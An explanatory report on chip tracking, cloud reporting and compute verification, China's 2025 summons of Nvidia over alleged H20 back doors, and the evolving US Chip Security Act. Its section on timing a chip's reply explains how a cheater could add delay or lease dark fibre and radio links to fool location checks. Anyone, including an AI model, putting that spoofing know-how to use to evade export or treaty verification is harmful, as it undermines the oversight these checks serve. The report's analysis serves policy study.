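# Chinese reactions to chip tracking and compute governance as ways to verify AI agreements

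## What are chip tracking, cloud reporting and compute verification?

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence by tracking, allocating or restricting compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Specialised chips in large data centres supply most of it. Some researchers want to use those chips to check whether states or companies follow agreed rules on AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and they call this compute verification. No treaty of that kind exists yet. However, the US has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022 through export controls (laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad). To make the controls harder to evade, US officials and legislators have turned to chip tracking (technical checks on where an exported chip is) and cloud reporting (requirements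 for firms that rent out compute to identify customers and report certain uses). These techniques overlap heavily with those proposed for compute verification, so a Chinese reaction to them is often a reaction to both export controls and verification, which makes it hard to interpret.

### Why chips make a good checkpoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for governing AI through compute. It singles out compute from the other inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and skilled people) because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

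Compute is detectable because AI clusters are large. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large power supply and is usually visible in satellite images. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and because a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Algorithms are not excludable in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

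Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 20,000 of them running at full speed for ninety days could perform roughly 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows only the size of the cluster can therefore work out that it could perform about sixteen times that many in ninety days.

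Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. At the time of their paper, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

The argument has weaknesses, and its proponents concede several. A state might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. An inspector who found the building would still not know what runs in it, since most data centres mix AI with other work. Training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to detect. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips, so any fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time.

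More important for China, these properties serve different people. An inspector needs compute to be detectable and quantifiable, while a seller who wants to refuse a buyer needs it to be excludable. Refusing is much easier if all the main suppliers are in the seller's own country or in friendly ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the same properties but adds that excludability makes compute "contested", because some countries already enforce export controls on key hardware.

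### US chip controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the first broad limits on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which pass data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023 BIS extended the limits to those chips, partly by using total processing performance (TPP), a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia then made the H20. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration abandoned in May. The US government also restricted the H20, then approved its sale in August 2025 in return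 for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump offered China the stronger H200 for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra, and in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming denial and began to judge each application. BIS said its conditions include customer screening by the Chinese buyer and independent testing of the product in the United States. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The newest rule, in force since 19 November, covers remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will serve a data centre providing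 more than 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

### Three families of tools

| Family | What it reveals | To whom | Can it restrict use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The greatest distance a chip can be from a known point | Whoever runs the timing servers: a chipmaker, a regulator or, in principle, a joint body | Only if the designer adds a lock that disables or slows the chip after a failed check |
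| Other hardware-enabled mechanisms | How much a chip has computed, how many chips work together, or some facts about a training run | Whoever the design lets read and authenticate the reports | Some only report; caps and licences can stop the chip |
| Cloud reporting | Who rents compute, how much, and sometimes for what | The cloud provider, then the government that the rule names | Yes, because the provider can refuse or end the service; the chip itself stays unchanged |

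*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "hardware-enabled mechanism" for any function embedded in AI hardware that serves a policy goal. The hardware can be a network card as well as a chip, and a software update can add the function without new hardware. Location verification fits this definition, but it has its own row because the American debate on chip tracking centers on it.

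Encrypted links between chips could show how many work as one cluster, and could cap the number. Offline licensing goes further by letting a chip compute only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. The issuer can halt the chip by not renewing the licence, so this design is very close to a kill switch, a function for disabling a device remotely.

The most useful device for an inspector checking an agreement would probably be a meter that counts a chip's operations. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers built them for debugging and they have little protection against tampering. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a more secure proposal: 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block would count down an allowance of use and could shut off essential circuits. Together they would take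 up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that such a mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to carry it. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari grades, those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Cloud reporting needs much less new technology. For billing, providers already record which chips a customer rents, for how many hours and how the chips are networked. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work. If providers also check customers' identities, as banks do, a government can find out who is training large models on rented chips. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for such checks on the foreign customers of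 US providers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cloud reporting also has obvious gaps, because a customer can split a job among several providers and a company with its own data centre leaves no rental records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international version in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider confirms the notice before giving the developer access to the chips.

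### Timing a chip's reply

GPS signals reach the inside of a data centre poorly, and a cheater can fake them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends timing a message to locate a chip instead.

The chip holds a secret key. A server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends it a fresh challenge. The chip uses the key to answer, the landmark checks that the answer came from the right chip, and it notes how long the exchange took. Signals in ordinary fibre-optic cable cover about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D the greatest possible distance in kilometres, then

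D = 200 × T

Suppose a company has registered a chip at a data centre in Jakarta, and a landmark server in the city sends the chip a signal and receives a reply 20 milliseconds later. The signal travelled at most 4,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 2,000 km of the server. Hainan, an island in China's far south, is about 2,700 km from Jakarta, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

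If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the limit grows to 6,000 km, and the circle includes most of China as well as Jakarta. The chip may have moved, but it may equally be where it should be, with the reply delayed by a congested line or by the owner on purpose. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes even when nobody interferes. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times further away. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so by this formula a reply that takes more than 200 milliseconds does not narrow down the chip's location at all.

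IAPS gives two examples using real measurements from Osaka. A reply from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the data centre can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which just excludes China. A reply from one in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka. IAPS concludes from the second measurement only that a location in China "cannot be ruled out" and that someone should investigate.

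A cheater can add delay and, contrary to the usual summary, can also remove some. Leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable with a private route, avoids the congestion and detours that slow ordinary traffic. That would mislead a landmark calibrated to typical internet speeds, but it would not beat the figure of 200 km per millisecond, which already assumes a direct and empty cable. Beating that figure requires something like a radio or laser link, on which signals can travel at up to 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier can put 300 into the formula and get a limit that no one can break, but the Tokyo reading then yields a circle of about 1,400 km, wide enough to include Shanghai. IAPS expects that chips whose locations are reported honestly would often fail so strict a test, perhaps more than half the time.

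The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on what happens after a slow reply. If a regulator only sends someone to check, a false alarm wastes an afternoon. But if the chip has a region lock, which shuts it down whenever it fails to prove its location, a poor connection could disable an honest customer's hardware. IAPS treats the lock as an optional addition to the timing check.

IAPS estimates that a system with a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and thinks chipmakers could probably add their part through a firmware update. It expects this system to deter most smugglers. A government that does not care about exposure would be much harder to counter, so IAPS calls for provably secure hardware or software in such cases, and it includes treaty verification among them.

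### One tool, two uses

A US regulator could use the Osaka landmark to find chips smuggled to Shanghai, which would help enforce a US export ban. A joint body could use the same landmark, and others like it, to help confirm an agreement by checking chips in both countries against a register that both governments had signed. The message and arithmetic are the same in both cases, but the two uses differ in whose chips are checked, who holds the keys, who sees the results and what happens after a failed check.

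O'Gara and colleagues advocate both uses in the same report. They suggest that trustworthy location data might spare third countries from wider export controls, and that licensing could build confidence in mutual compliance. But they start from rules "agreed by democratic nations", and the international agreements they imagine for location checks would restrict advanced hardware to actors that meet standards of responsible development. An official in Beijing could reasonably read that as technology denial (keeping a rival from obtaining a technology) carried out through a treaty.

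Export enforcement and verification of an AI agreement can both use chip tracking, but they need different information. An export enforcer wants to confirm that a chip is outside China. A party to an AI agreement already knows that China has chips and wants to know what they are doing, which location data cannot show. Checks built into Nvidia's products would also not cover Huawei's. The tracking closest to adoption, including the checks in the Chip Security Act, an American bill, would therefore do little for verification without metering, inspection or reports on workloads.

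Countries also need to trust the device itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software together, so that each can be confident they contain no back door (a hidden way to reach or control a device that bypasses its normal security). Several groups have sketched designs for mutual verification along these lines. The board reports expert estimates for hardware-based checks between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

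### Who speaks for China

"Beijing" refers to several institutions, and their statements carry different weight. The safest rule is to rank acts above statements. Unlike a spokesperson making a remark, a ministry that issues a regulation, refuses a licence or summons a company binds others and accepts some disadvantage itself.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security, and also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. When it calls a foreign chip a security risk, Chinese companies have strong reason to hesitate before buying, whatever the technical merits. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responds to foreign export controls and administers China's own. Its numbered announcements have legal force, and its prepared statements are the best evidence of the official line on US chip rules. Neither body gives a neutral reading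 of what a chip can do, because the CAC's remit is to look for security threats and MOFCOM often speaks in the middle of a trade negotiation.

The Foreign Ministry holds a press conference on most working days and answers nearly every question, often with a set formula. One such answer shows what China is willing to say in public, but little about how anyone in government has analysed the question. A change in the formula deserves more attention than a repetition. Position papers carry more weight than either because other parts of the government have usually cleared them. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, has more authority than any spokesperson's statement.

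Party and state media outlets should be assessed individually. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and its commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng give an authoritative view on foreign affairs. *Global Times*, which belongs to the same group, is more strident and has more freedom to exaggerate. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, often carries pointed arguments about disputes with Washington. Its claims may anticipate official policy or may only be meant to apply pressure, so they should not count as government findings unless a ministry repeats them.

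Scholars at university institutes, such as those at Tsinghua in Beijing, speak for themselves, within limits that everyone involved understands. Some advise ministries, and some take part in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between scholars, scientists and former officials from different countries. These scholars are often the only people in China who discuss verification in any technical detail, so their papers may be more informative on that subject than government press conferences, though the papers do not commit the government to anything.

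## Why did China summon Nvidia over chip tracking in 2025?

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. Chinese regulators had acted against American chipmakers before, but the newsletter Geopolitechs noted in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) that this case was new because the CAC gave American plans for chip tracking as a main reason. The CAC offered no evidence that anyone had found a back door in an H20. Judging whether it feared one or made the accusation for other reasons depends largely on events in the months before and after.

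### From the April ban to the July summons

The US government stopped shipments of the H20 to China in April 2025. At least one American think tank paper had recommended that BIS halt the shipments and also track chips after export. The Institute for Progress published that paper, *The H20 Problem*, shortly before Nvidia disclosed the government's decision.

In early May, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts agreed, according to the Reuters article, which Air Freight News reprinted. On 9 May, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. Eight House members from both parties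 introduced their version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill received little or no significant media attention at first, according to Asia Times.

The H20 then became part of a trade negotiation, although the two governments disagree about how. According to Asia Times, China agreed after talks in London in June to resume shipments of rare earth minerals, and the United States agreed in return to allow exports of the H20, chip design software and aircraft engine parts. MOFCOM denied that Washington had lifted the ban at China's request. In July, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by saying that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports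 that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after that.

On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on WeChat that foreign chips, devices and software might contain back doors that their makers had planted during design or manufacture. It suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. That same week the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called on officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. By late July, chip tracking was US administration policy as well as a proposal in Congress.

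On 29 July Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion. The same day, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng finished two days of trade talks in Sweden. The CAC summoned Nvidia two days later.

### The CAC's two grounds

In a notice only a few sentences long, the CAC asserted that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. As grounds, it said that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. The CAC therefore required the company to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and back doors in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

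Neither ground is specific to the H20. A demand that future chips include a function suggests, if anything, that current chips lack it, or at least that nobody in Congress can rely on it. The second ground concerns what Nvidia could do, yet the notice goes on to refer to "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in a chip already on sale without citing any test result.

The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law (Article 56), the Data Security Law (Article 44) and the Personal Information Protection Law (Article 64), each of which lets the authorities summon a company when they discover significant risks. A summons is not normally a penalty, but it puts the burden on the company to show that its product is safe. A fine might follow, though Geopolitechs puts the maximum for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), roughly the price of six H20s.

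The main threat to Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory chipmaker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other companies became wary of them too. Nvidia already faced a Chinese antitrust investigation, opened in December 2024, but experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* described the summons as an early supervisory step and not a formal probe. Even in the state newspaper *China Daily*, Ma (2025), in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, treated the risks as unproven, writing that they would deal Nvidia a huge blow "if validated".

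The notice does not name the American experts, but a report that evening from the state broadcaster's English-language channel strongly suggests that Foster is one of them. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) puts the sentence about US experts directly before his remark that much of the tracking technology is already built in. If he is one of the experts, the CAC's two grounds come largely from him. He wanted tracking to be compulsory and made that remark to show that this was practical. Reuters' unnamed technical experts may be the others.

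### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia replied within hours that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The next day, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs", according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. News outlets around the world attributed the commentary to *People's Daily*, which would have made it close to an official judgment by the party leadership.

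David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese-language media, traced the *People's Daily* commentary to the WeChat account of the paper's commentary department. It never appeared in the newspaper itself. Its author, a young editor called Meng Fanzhe, also appeared in a chatty video version and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". Commentaries that speak for the leadership carry the anonymous byline "People's Daily commentator". Bandurski compares Meng's piece to the attack-dog work that the party usually leaves to *Global Times*, and it should be given about as much weight as a *Global Times* commentary.

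On 5 August, Nvidia published a longer answer in English and Chinese, Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The words "should not" were probably meant for Washington, since Reber also mentioned that some "pundits and policymakers" wanted to require such controls. In the ChinaTalk newsletter issue *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?*, Schneider and Zhang suggest that Chinese security officials benefited from making trouble for Nvidia because it gave the company a reason to fight the tracking bill in Congress.

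Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to listen to calls, as a warning. Ma and Wu (2025) discussed the same chip in *Global Times*. Their article, *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (roughly, "Beware! There are plenty of ways to put a back door in a chip"), presented it as proof that American intelligence agencies had put back doors in chips before.

Their article also contains the best technical argument on the Chinese side. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, pointed out that Nvidia keeps most of the H20's design secret and does not publish the source code of key drivers and firmware. Outsiders therefore cannot quickly check Nvidia's denial by taking the product apart. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, added that drivers change with every update and few customers can inspect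 each new version for hidden code. He also claimed that US agencies could plant a back door without the manufacturer's help, citing an American intelligence operative who, he said, had broken into a US hard-disk company and altered its firmware.

If Zhou is right, no statement by Nvidia could settle the matter, because Nvidia might not know. But the argument applies to almost any complex foreign product, so it gives no special reason to suspect the H20. In another, weaker example from the article, Ma and Wu describe a hidden setting in Intel's Management Engine, a small controller inside most Intel chipsets, as a possible back door for the National Security Agency. But they also say that the setting turns the controller off, which a government worried about the controller might want to do on its own computers.

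### How a think-tank report became evidence of a back door

Ten days after the summons, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian published the most detailed version of the case against the H20, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). The article supports its claim that the technology is mature by citing two American sources, Foster and *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

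The post first describes ways to sabotage a chip. A circuit in the H20's power module could cut the supply once the chip had run for a set time or reached a set temperature. Altered start-up firmware could stop a chip from booting if it was in the wrong place or lacked authorisation. An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could activate a hidden function. A security expert at the Chinese firm Qianxin told the account that a hardware back door of this kind would be fairly easy to add during production, though expensive, and that combining hardware and software would be more flexible.

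The post's most vivid example of what someone could build is an H20 that shuts itself down after 500 hours, about three weeks of continuous use. Chinese companies had built AI systems around H20s before the April ban, so they would have noticed a timer that short. A longer timer, or a shutdown triggered by a signal, would be much harder to rule out.

Yuyuan Tantian then discusses on-chip governance, CNAS's term for hardware-enabled mechanisms. CNAS did publish the passages that Yuyuan Tantian attributes to it, though the wording differs.

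| Subject | Yuyuan Tantian's version | CNAS's text |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Nvidia's AI chips already have most of the necessary functions, some of them not yet activated | Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features, but AI chips still lack parts of the proposed design |
| Licences | The manufacturer can stop renewing a licence after a violation, and the chip stops working | The same, for example if the owner obtained the chip illegally or refuses a legally required check |
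| Monitoring | Hardware records training tasks and computing load to enforce US rules | Users make claims about their work that others can verify without seeing sensitive data |
| Incentives | Washington can relax export controls for companies that install "back doors" | Washington can promise access to export markets, including lower-risk customers in China, to companies that install specified security features |

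Yuyuan Tantian's largest change was to present CNAS's proposal as a mechanism the United States had already "systematically designed". CNAS was recommending a policy, and asked the White House to set up a working group to pursue it. The first row of the table shows how the argument gets from there to the H20. CNAS's examples of deployed features include the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps and Google's remote checks that the chips in its own data centres are uncompromised. A regulator could build a licensing system on similar technology, but its presence in a chip does not mean that anyone has done so. CNAS thought that leading firms would need at least another 18 months to make the technology adequately secure, and warned that commercial versions were not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. That falls short of "mature", so Foster and Reuters'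 experts are likelier sources for the CAC's notice than CNAS is. Yuyuan Tantian probably added the report afterwards as support.

The post also leaves out two passages that are important for verification. In the first, CNAS wrote that on-chip governance "does not require secret monitoring of users" or insecure back doors. In the second, it proposed that the same mechanisms could later help enforce international agreements on the training and use of large AI models, by giving the parties a verification platform they could trust.

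The full report would not have reassured a Chinese official much, though. It presents export control enforcement as the most promising near-term use for the technology, and its example of a more adversarial environment is the export of controlled chips to China. It suggests that firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. Once the features are in place, it says, "they need not be used immediately" and would allow a rapid response to new threats. An openly announced licence is not a back door, but it would still work as a kill switch, presumably controlled by the United States or an American company. Yuyuan Tantian misdescribed the H20 based on this report, but the ambition to control exported chips in this way was in the report.

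The post's last two complaints are about the H20's performance rather than its security. It calls the chip backward, with about 20% of the H100's overall computing power, and inefficient, at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt when the Chinese energy-saving standard is 0.5. Both shortcomings result from the H20 being an H100 cut down to satisfy US limits. The post ends by reminding consumers that they can choose not to buy the chip.

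### Buying guidance, from the H20 to the H200

By then Chinese officials had also been privately discouraging companies from using the H20, in notices sent over several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. One Chinese data-centre operator told the *Financial Times* that buying H20s when domestic alternatives existed had become "politically incorrect", Schneider and Zhang report. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said in August that it had enough chips and no plans to buy the H20, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's press digest *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

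The accusation of secret tracking gained some support on 13 August, when Reuters reported that US officials had been hiding tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips to catch smugglers. Zhang and Woo report in *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking* that a Chinese response called the United States a "surveillance empire". Officials had added these devices to suspect shipments, so the Reuters report isn't evidence about what is built into an H20 sold under licence. But it made Zhou's claim that US agencies interfere with hardware easier to believe.

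In November 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The reported order covered foreign AI chips in general, including those nobody had accused of containing back doors.

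When Trump offered China the much stronger H200 in December, the Chinese debate was mostly about dependence. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes the H20 as Chinese observers' clearest proof that Washington can quickly withdraw what it has granted. The state-run *Economic Daily* argued in a commentary that month that a temporary loosening would not repair trust. The required testing in the United States may have made suspicion worse, since anyone who thinks American agencies tamper with hardware in transit would be wary of chips that had to pass through an American laboratory.

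Beijing did not block the H200 completely. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had been told to keep the chip out and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large technology companies. Nvidia's later licensed sales confirm that some Chinese customers could still buy its chips, and the unexplained halt that followed is poor evidence of Beijing's intentions.

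### Fear, industrial policy or leverage?

The case that China had real security fears is stronger than many Western accounts suggested. Security officials issued their warning before the summons, the White House had just endorsed location verification, and customers could not inspect Nvidia's firmware. The long gap between Foster's remarks in early May and the summons at the end of July is consistent with such fears, because there was little reason to warn buyers about a chip that Washington would not let them buy. The stronger rules for government work also make sense, since a foreign power's ability to switch off a chip is a serious danger for a ministry but only an inconvenience for a company that runs a chatbot.

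Fear of a back door is a poor explanation for how China treated the Nvidia chips already in use. Chinese data centres held many H20s and other Nvidia products in July 2025, and a hidden switch in those would be just as dangerous as one in a new delivery. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China asked for documents and did not order anyone to disconnect the chips. Fear of a back door also doesn't explain the complaints about energy efficiency or the later decision to admit a more powerful Nvidia chip.

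**Support for domestic chipmakers** explains more of what Beijing did. The security ministry recommended Chinese chips, the private notices steered demand away from Nvidia, and the rule for state-funded data centres guaranteed Chinese manufacturers a market. The timing also fits, since the CAC acted two days after news that 300,000 H20s were on order. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the American hope of keeping China dependent on US technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

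But industrial policy cannot easily explain why the campaign was so half-hearted. Huawei could not supply the whole Chinese market, and the AI company DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to the *Financial Times* report that Schneider and Zhang cite. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. That shortage would explain why Beijing let some foreign chips in, but not why the CAC needed to mention tracking, since the data-centre rule shows that officials could favour Chinese chips without accusing anyone of sabotage.

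**Leverage in trade talks** is the explanation that best fits the dates. According to the technology news site Notebookcheck, Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics argued that Beijing now saw Nvidia's hardware as a bargaining chip, while Charlie Chai of 86Research expected mainly symbolic pressure because so many Chinese developers depend on CUDA. Schneider and Zhang suggest that China may have treated the return of the H20 as an unwanted and possibly dangerous gift so that its negotiators would not have to make concessions on rare earths or tariffs in exchange. MOFCOM's denial that China had asked for the chip fits this motive well.

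Nobody has identified what Beijing wanted in exchange for dropping the matter, which weakens this explanation. A negotiator who makes a threat normally lets the other side know how to end it. The private notices would also be an odd bargaining tactic, because they were meant to change what Chinese companies bought, and the public learned of them only through unnamed sources. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two governments were negotiating for much of that summer and almost any summons would have fallen close to a meeting.

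Schneider and Zhang think that a body above the individual ministries must have approved the campaign. That is plausible, but the ministries may have acted on the same opportunity for different reasons. Most likely, security officials already distrusted foreign chips, and the American debate gave them a specific reason they could quote. Industrial planners then had the most to gain from keeping up the pressure, and the trade talks influenced when the complaint became public. If so, a chip that Chinese engineers could inspect thoroughly would address the security officials' objection but not the planners'.

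## Does the American tracking bill contain the back door that Beijing describes?

When the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it complained that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking and location functions. The Chip Security Act, which would require them, was then two months old, and its sponsors have rewritten it several times since. No version contains a back door in the ordinary sense, because the requirements would be public law, known to every buyer. But the Chinese charge combines three claims: that chips will report their location, that someone will be able to shut them down remotely, and that they will monitor what their users do. Behind these is a fourth worry, that functions built for one purpose will later be used for another. The bill would require location checks but not remote shutdown or access to users' data, though its original version did prepare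 for stronger functions to be added later.

### From a location order to a choice of checks

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the US House version of the *Chip Security Act* on 15 May 2025. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it or moved it between or within foreign countries. The bill covered four entries in the US export control list, two for advanced chips and two for computers that contain them, along with any similar entries. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the thresholds in those entries, and Washington restricted it through a separate notice to the company. So the bill may not have covered the H20, the chip that the CAC was asking about.

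The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a much-changed version of the bill on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main clauses at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, though Rehman has no legal background and wants the bill to be tougher. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarises the same version.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | As the committee passed it, March 2026 |
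|---|---|---|
| Chips | Four named entries in the export control list, and similar ones | Advanced AI chips under existing export controls |
| Basic requirement | Location verification on every chip | A reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", such as on-site audits, company attestations or location pings |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Duty to inform BIS | When a licence holder has credible information that a chip has moved, changed hands or suffered tampering | Whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip, after reasonable time for repairs |
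| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Result of the study | Commerce must require any mechanism it judges appropriate | Commerce may require it |

Under the committee's version, Commerce chooses among the methods and needs to choose only one. Pings are the timing checks that IAPS recommends. In an audit, someone visits the data centre and counts the chips. Rehman objects to the bill's "periodic" audits because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware out, or borrow chips back, before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason.

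The third method, in which a company attests that all the chips are present, is of little use to a Chinese company. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August draft, required the attesting company to have its headquarters in the United States, or to be a subsidiary of a company that did, and to keep the chips under continuous secure control. That suits an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia. A Chinese company running its own servers would probably have to accept pings or foreign auditors.

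The new duty to inform BIS could also affect many honest owners. Suppose a data centre with 1,000 tracked chips loses its outside connection for a week. Under the May text, the seller would not have to report this, because a lost connection is not credible information that anyone has moved a chip. Under the committee's text, all the chips would be unconfirmed, and someone would have to tell BIS if the repair took unreasonably long.

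Huizenga softened this duty in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he drafted for the annual defence bill in late June. The amendment says the regulations "may include" a reporting requirement, so Commerce could leave it out. Commerce could also set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of smuggling. It would have to propose flexible arrangements for countries with data localisation or privacy laws, and China has both. A Chinese buyer might therefore be exempted from sending some data abroad, or might face the strictest checks.

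### Foster's start-up lock

Ten days before Huizenga introduced the bill, his Democratic co-sponsor Bill Foster described a more ambitious plan. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster wanted rules to track chips, to make sure they stayed where their export licences allowed, and rules to prevent chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

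This second idea is a kill switch, because the chip would presumably be useless after its next restart if Washington withheld the licence. Reuters described it as technically harder than location verification. Foster thought it was time to start discussing both ideas with chipmakers and asking how they would build them.

The bill did not order such a lock, but it did order Commerce to study something close to one. Within a year, officials would have to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which would include slowing them down or stopping them. If officials judged a method appropriate, they would have to require it on new exports within two years of finishing the study.

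The same study was to cover "workload verification methods", or ways to check what kind of computing a chip is doing. This was the part of the bill closest to what an inspector would need under an AI agreement. The August 2025 draft omitted both items. Without them, the bill was less threatening to a foreign buyer but also less useful as a first step towards verification.

### Location, shutdown and users' data

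Beijing is mostly right about **location reporting**. The original bill required location checks. The later versions let Commerce rely on audits or attestations instead, but these are still meant to establish where chips are. The later versions also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Under the June amendment, Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The Congressional Budget Office expects that even companies that need no export licence would have to answer such requests.

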